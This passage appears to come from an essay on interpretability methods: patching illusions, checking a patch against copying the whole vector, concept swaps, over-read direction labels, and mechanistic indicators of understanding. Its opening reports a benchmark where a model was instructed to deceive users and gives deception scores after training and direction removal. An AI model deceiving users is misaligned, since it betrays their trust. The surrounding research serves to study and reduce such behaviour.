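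The results were less clear on a second benchmark, in which the model had instructions to deceive users. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions for 63 such words raised it to 0.23. But this time the removal also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48.

### When an intervention creates its own effect

All of these tests assume that an intervention reveals what the model normally does, but it may instead make the model do something it would never otherwise do. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen with patching, copying all or part of a vector from the model's run on one text into its run on another.

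Suppose a vector has two entries. The first is 1 on text A and −1 on text B, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 on both texts, though the answer would change if it were 1. Copying the whole vector from the run on A into the run on B changes it from (−1, 0) to (1, 0), and the answer stays the same.

Now suppose a researcher copies only the component along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. This component is 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1):

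(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, though it wasn't 1 on either text, and the answer changes. This happens because v combines an entry that differs between the texts but doesn't affect the answer with one that could affect the answer but is the same on both texts. The researcher might wrongly conclude from the changed answer that v carries the difference between the texts.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in a task where a model must choose between two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired answer, and found a direction inside an MLP that appeared to encode the positions of the names, although that MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. MLPs are especially prone to such misleading results because the matrix that produces their output ignores many directions. Makelov and colleagues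 also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, mention that not everyone accepts that such cases are illusions. They propose checking a patch by comparing its effect with that of copying the whole vector. They prove that for small changes, the effects of parts at right angles to one another add up to the effect of the whole. In the example above, the diagonal v moves the second entry by 1, the other diagonal moves it by −1, and the two together move it by 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the vector moves the answer in the opposite direction.

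This happens often with directions trained to have a large effect. In one small Qwen model that read film reviews, a DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole vector did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole vector, most of the excess disappeared. Earlier in the network, some trained directions had an effect even where replacing the whole vector had no detectable effect. Most of the excess there came from changes in attention weights, so an intervention on a concept can also redirect attention heads to a position they would otherwise have given little weight.

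The J-lens swaps are less prone to these problems because they act on the residual stream and use vectors averaged over ordinary text, not trained on the test questions. But unlike a patch, a swap doesn't copy values from a real run. With the earlier strengths of 4 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", a doubled swap would change them to −3 and 7.5. The model may never produce such values by itself, so the 101 successes with doubled swaps are weaker evidence of normal use than the 76 with ordinary ones. Copying the whole vector from a prompt about ants would be a useful comparison.

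The opposite mistake is to conclude that the model doesn't use a concept because intervening on it had no effect, when another copy of the information may have survived or another head may have compensated.

### What a label adds

Even a well-controlled intervention tests only a direction. The direction's name comes from people or from a list of tokens, and it can suggest much more than anyone has tested. Someone who reads "spider" in a list may think of an animal that has eight legs and two body parts and hides in corners, but the swap shows only that the direction affects the number of legs the model gives.

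An experiment involving the word "BUT" shows how easy it is to read too much into a readout. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obvious right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then began its reply with the option it had rejected. "BUT" became prominent in the readout just after that choice, much more so than in the base model or when the reply began with a factual error. Yet in 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had been given.

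Gurnee and colleagues describe this as an internal objection that the model does not express. The controls make it likely that the signal is related to the model's earlier choice. But an objection normally includes a reason against the option, and the readout shows only a strong disposition towards the word "BUT". A first test would be to remove that direction and check whether the model then argues differently.

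A label can also be correct in one setting and misleading in another. For example, the label "factual" was misleading after the conversation about chakras. Testing a label therefore means checking what else activates the direction and whether the direction affects the other answers its label suggests it should.

### Grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the widely shared idea that understanding consists in grasping connections. They distinguish three varieties of understanding by the mechanism behind each.

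Conceptual understanding means connecting different appearances of the same thing. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responds to the bridge's name, descriptions of it in several languages, and photographs of it. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting concepts into facts, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist, and keeping track of facts that change. Principled understanding means replacing many separate facts with a rule that explains them.

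Their evidence for principled understanding includes grokking, in which a small network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly begins to solve new ones. By several measures, the network usually becomes simpler at the same time, as one would expect if a short rule had replaced a long list of memorised examples.

The experiments in this section fit the scheme fairly well. A single swap of "France" changes the capital, the language and the continent, which is evidence that the model's facts about a country are connected. The binding experiments come closer to showing that a model keeps track of a changing situation. But none of the J-lens swaps shows that a model grasps principles, since a model could have just memorised that ants have six legs. A correct answer also doesn't show how the model reached it. For example, the concordance heads accept a correct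 sum without clear signs that the model has added the numbers.

Beckmann and Queloz argue against the deflationary view that language models only match statistical patterns in words. In its crudest form, the view is that a model is like an enormous table that lists a continuation for every text. The spider swap is hard to explain that way, because such a table would go straight from the prompt to "8", with no intermediate "spider" to replace.

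A more careful sceptic can accept the swap and still deny that the model has a concept of spiders. People write about spiders in ways that depend on what spiders are like, so any system that predicts their texts efficiently will need internal variables that correlate with spiders. Finding such a variable is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show that the variable is about spiders in the way a person's concept is.

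Beckmann and Queloz raise this objection themselves. They answer that a representation must do more than correlate with its object. It has to play a causal role in how the model deals with that object, and the model's success has to depend on it. When researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This clearly shows that the feature plays a causal role, but it is poor evidence that the model's success depends on the feature, because the setting was extreme and the answer was false.

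The false answer does bear on another requirement, that someone who has a concept can apply it wrongly. A thermometer that reads too high is wrong only because its function is to show the temperature. Beckmann and Queloz cite the view that training also gives a model's internal states functions, by selecting them for their effects. But training selects those states for predicting the next token, so a sceptic can reply that the feature's function is to predict text about the bridge, and that any link to the bridge itself depends on the people who wrote the text. Beckmann and Queloz lend this reply some support when they note that a model never learns a distinction that doesn't help with prediction.

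No swap can settle that dispute, because both sides can predict the same result. The evidence does support a more practical point. Beckmann and Queloz expect simple heuristics and more sophisticated mechanisms to operate together in the same model, and recommend asking which of them is responsible for a given task. Sonnet 4.5 used "Spanish" to name an author but apparently not to continue the text in Spanish. Showing that a model uses a concept to answer one question is therefore weak evidence that it will answer the next one in the same way.
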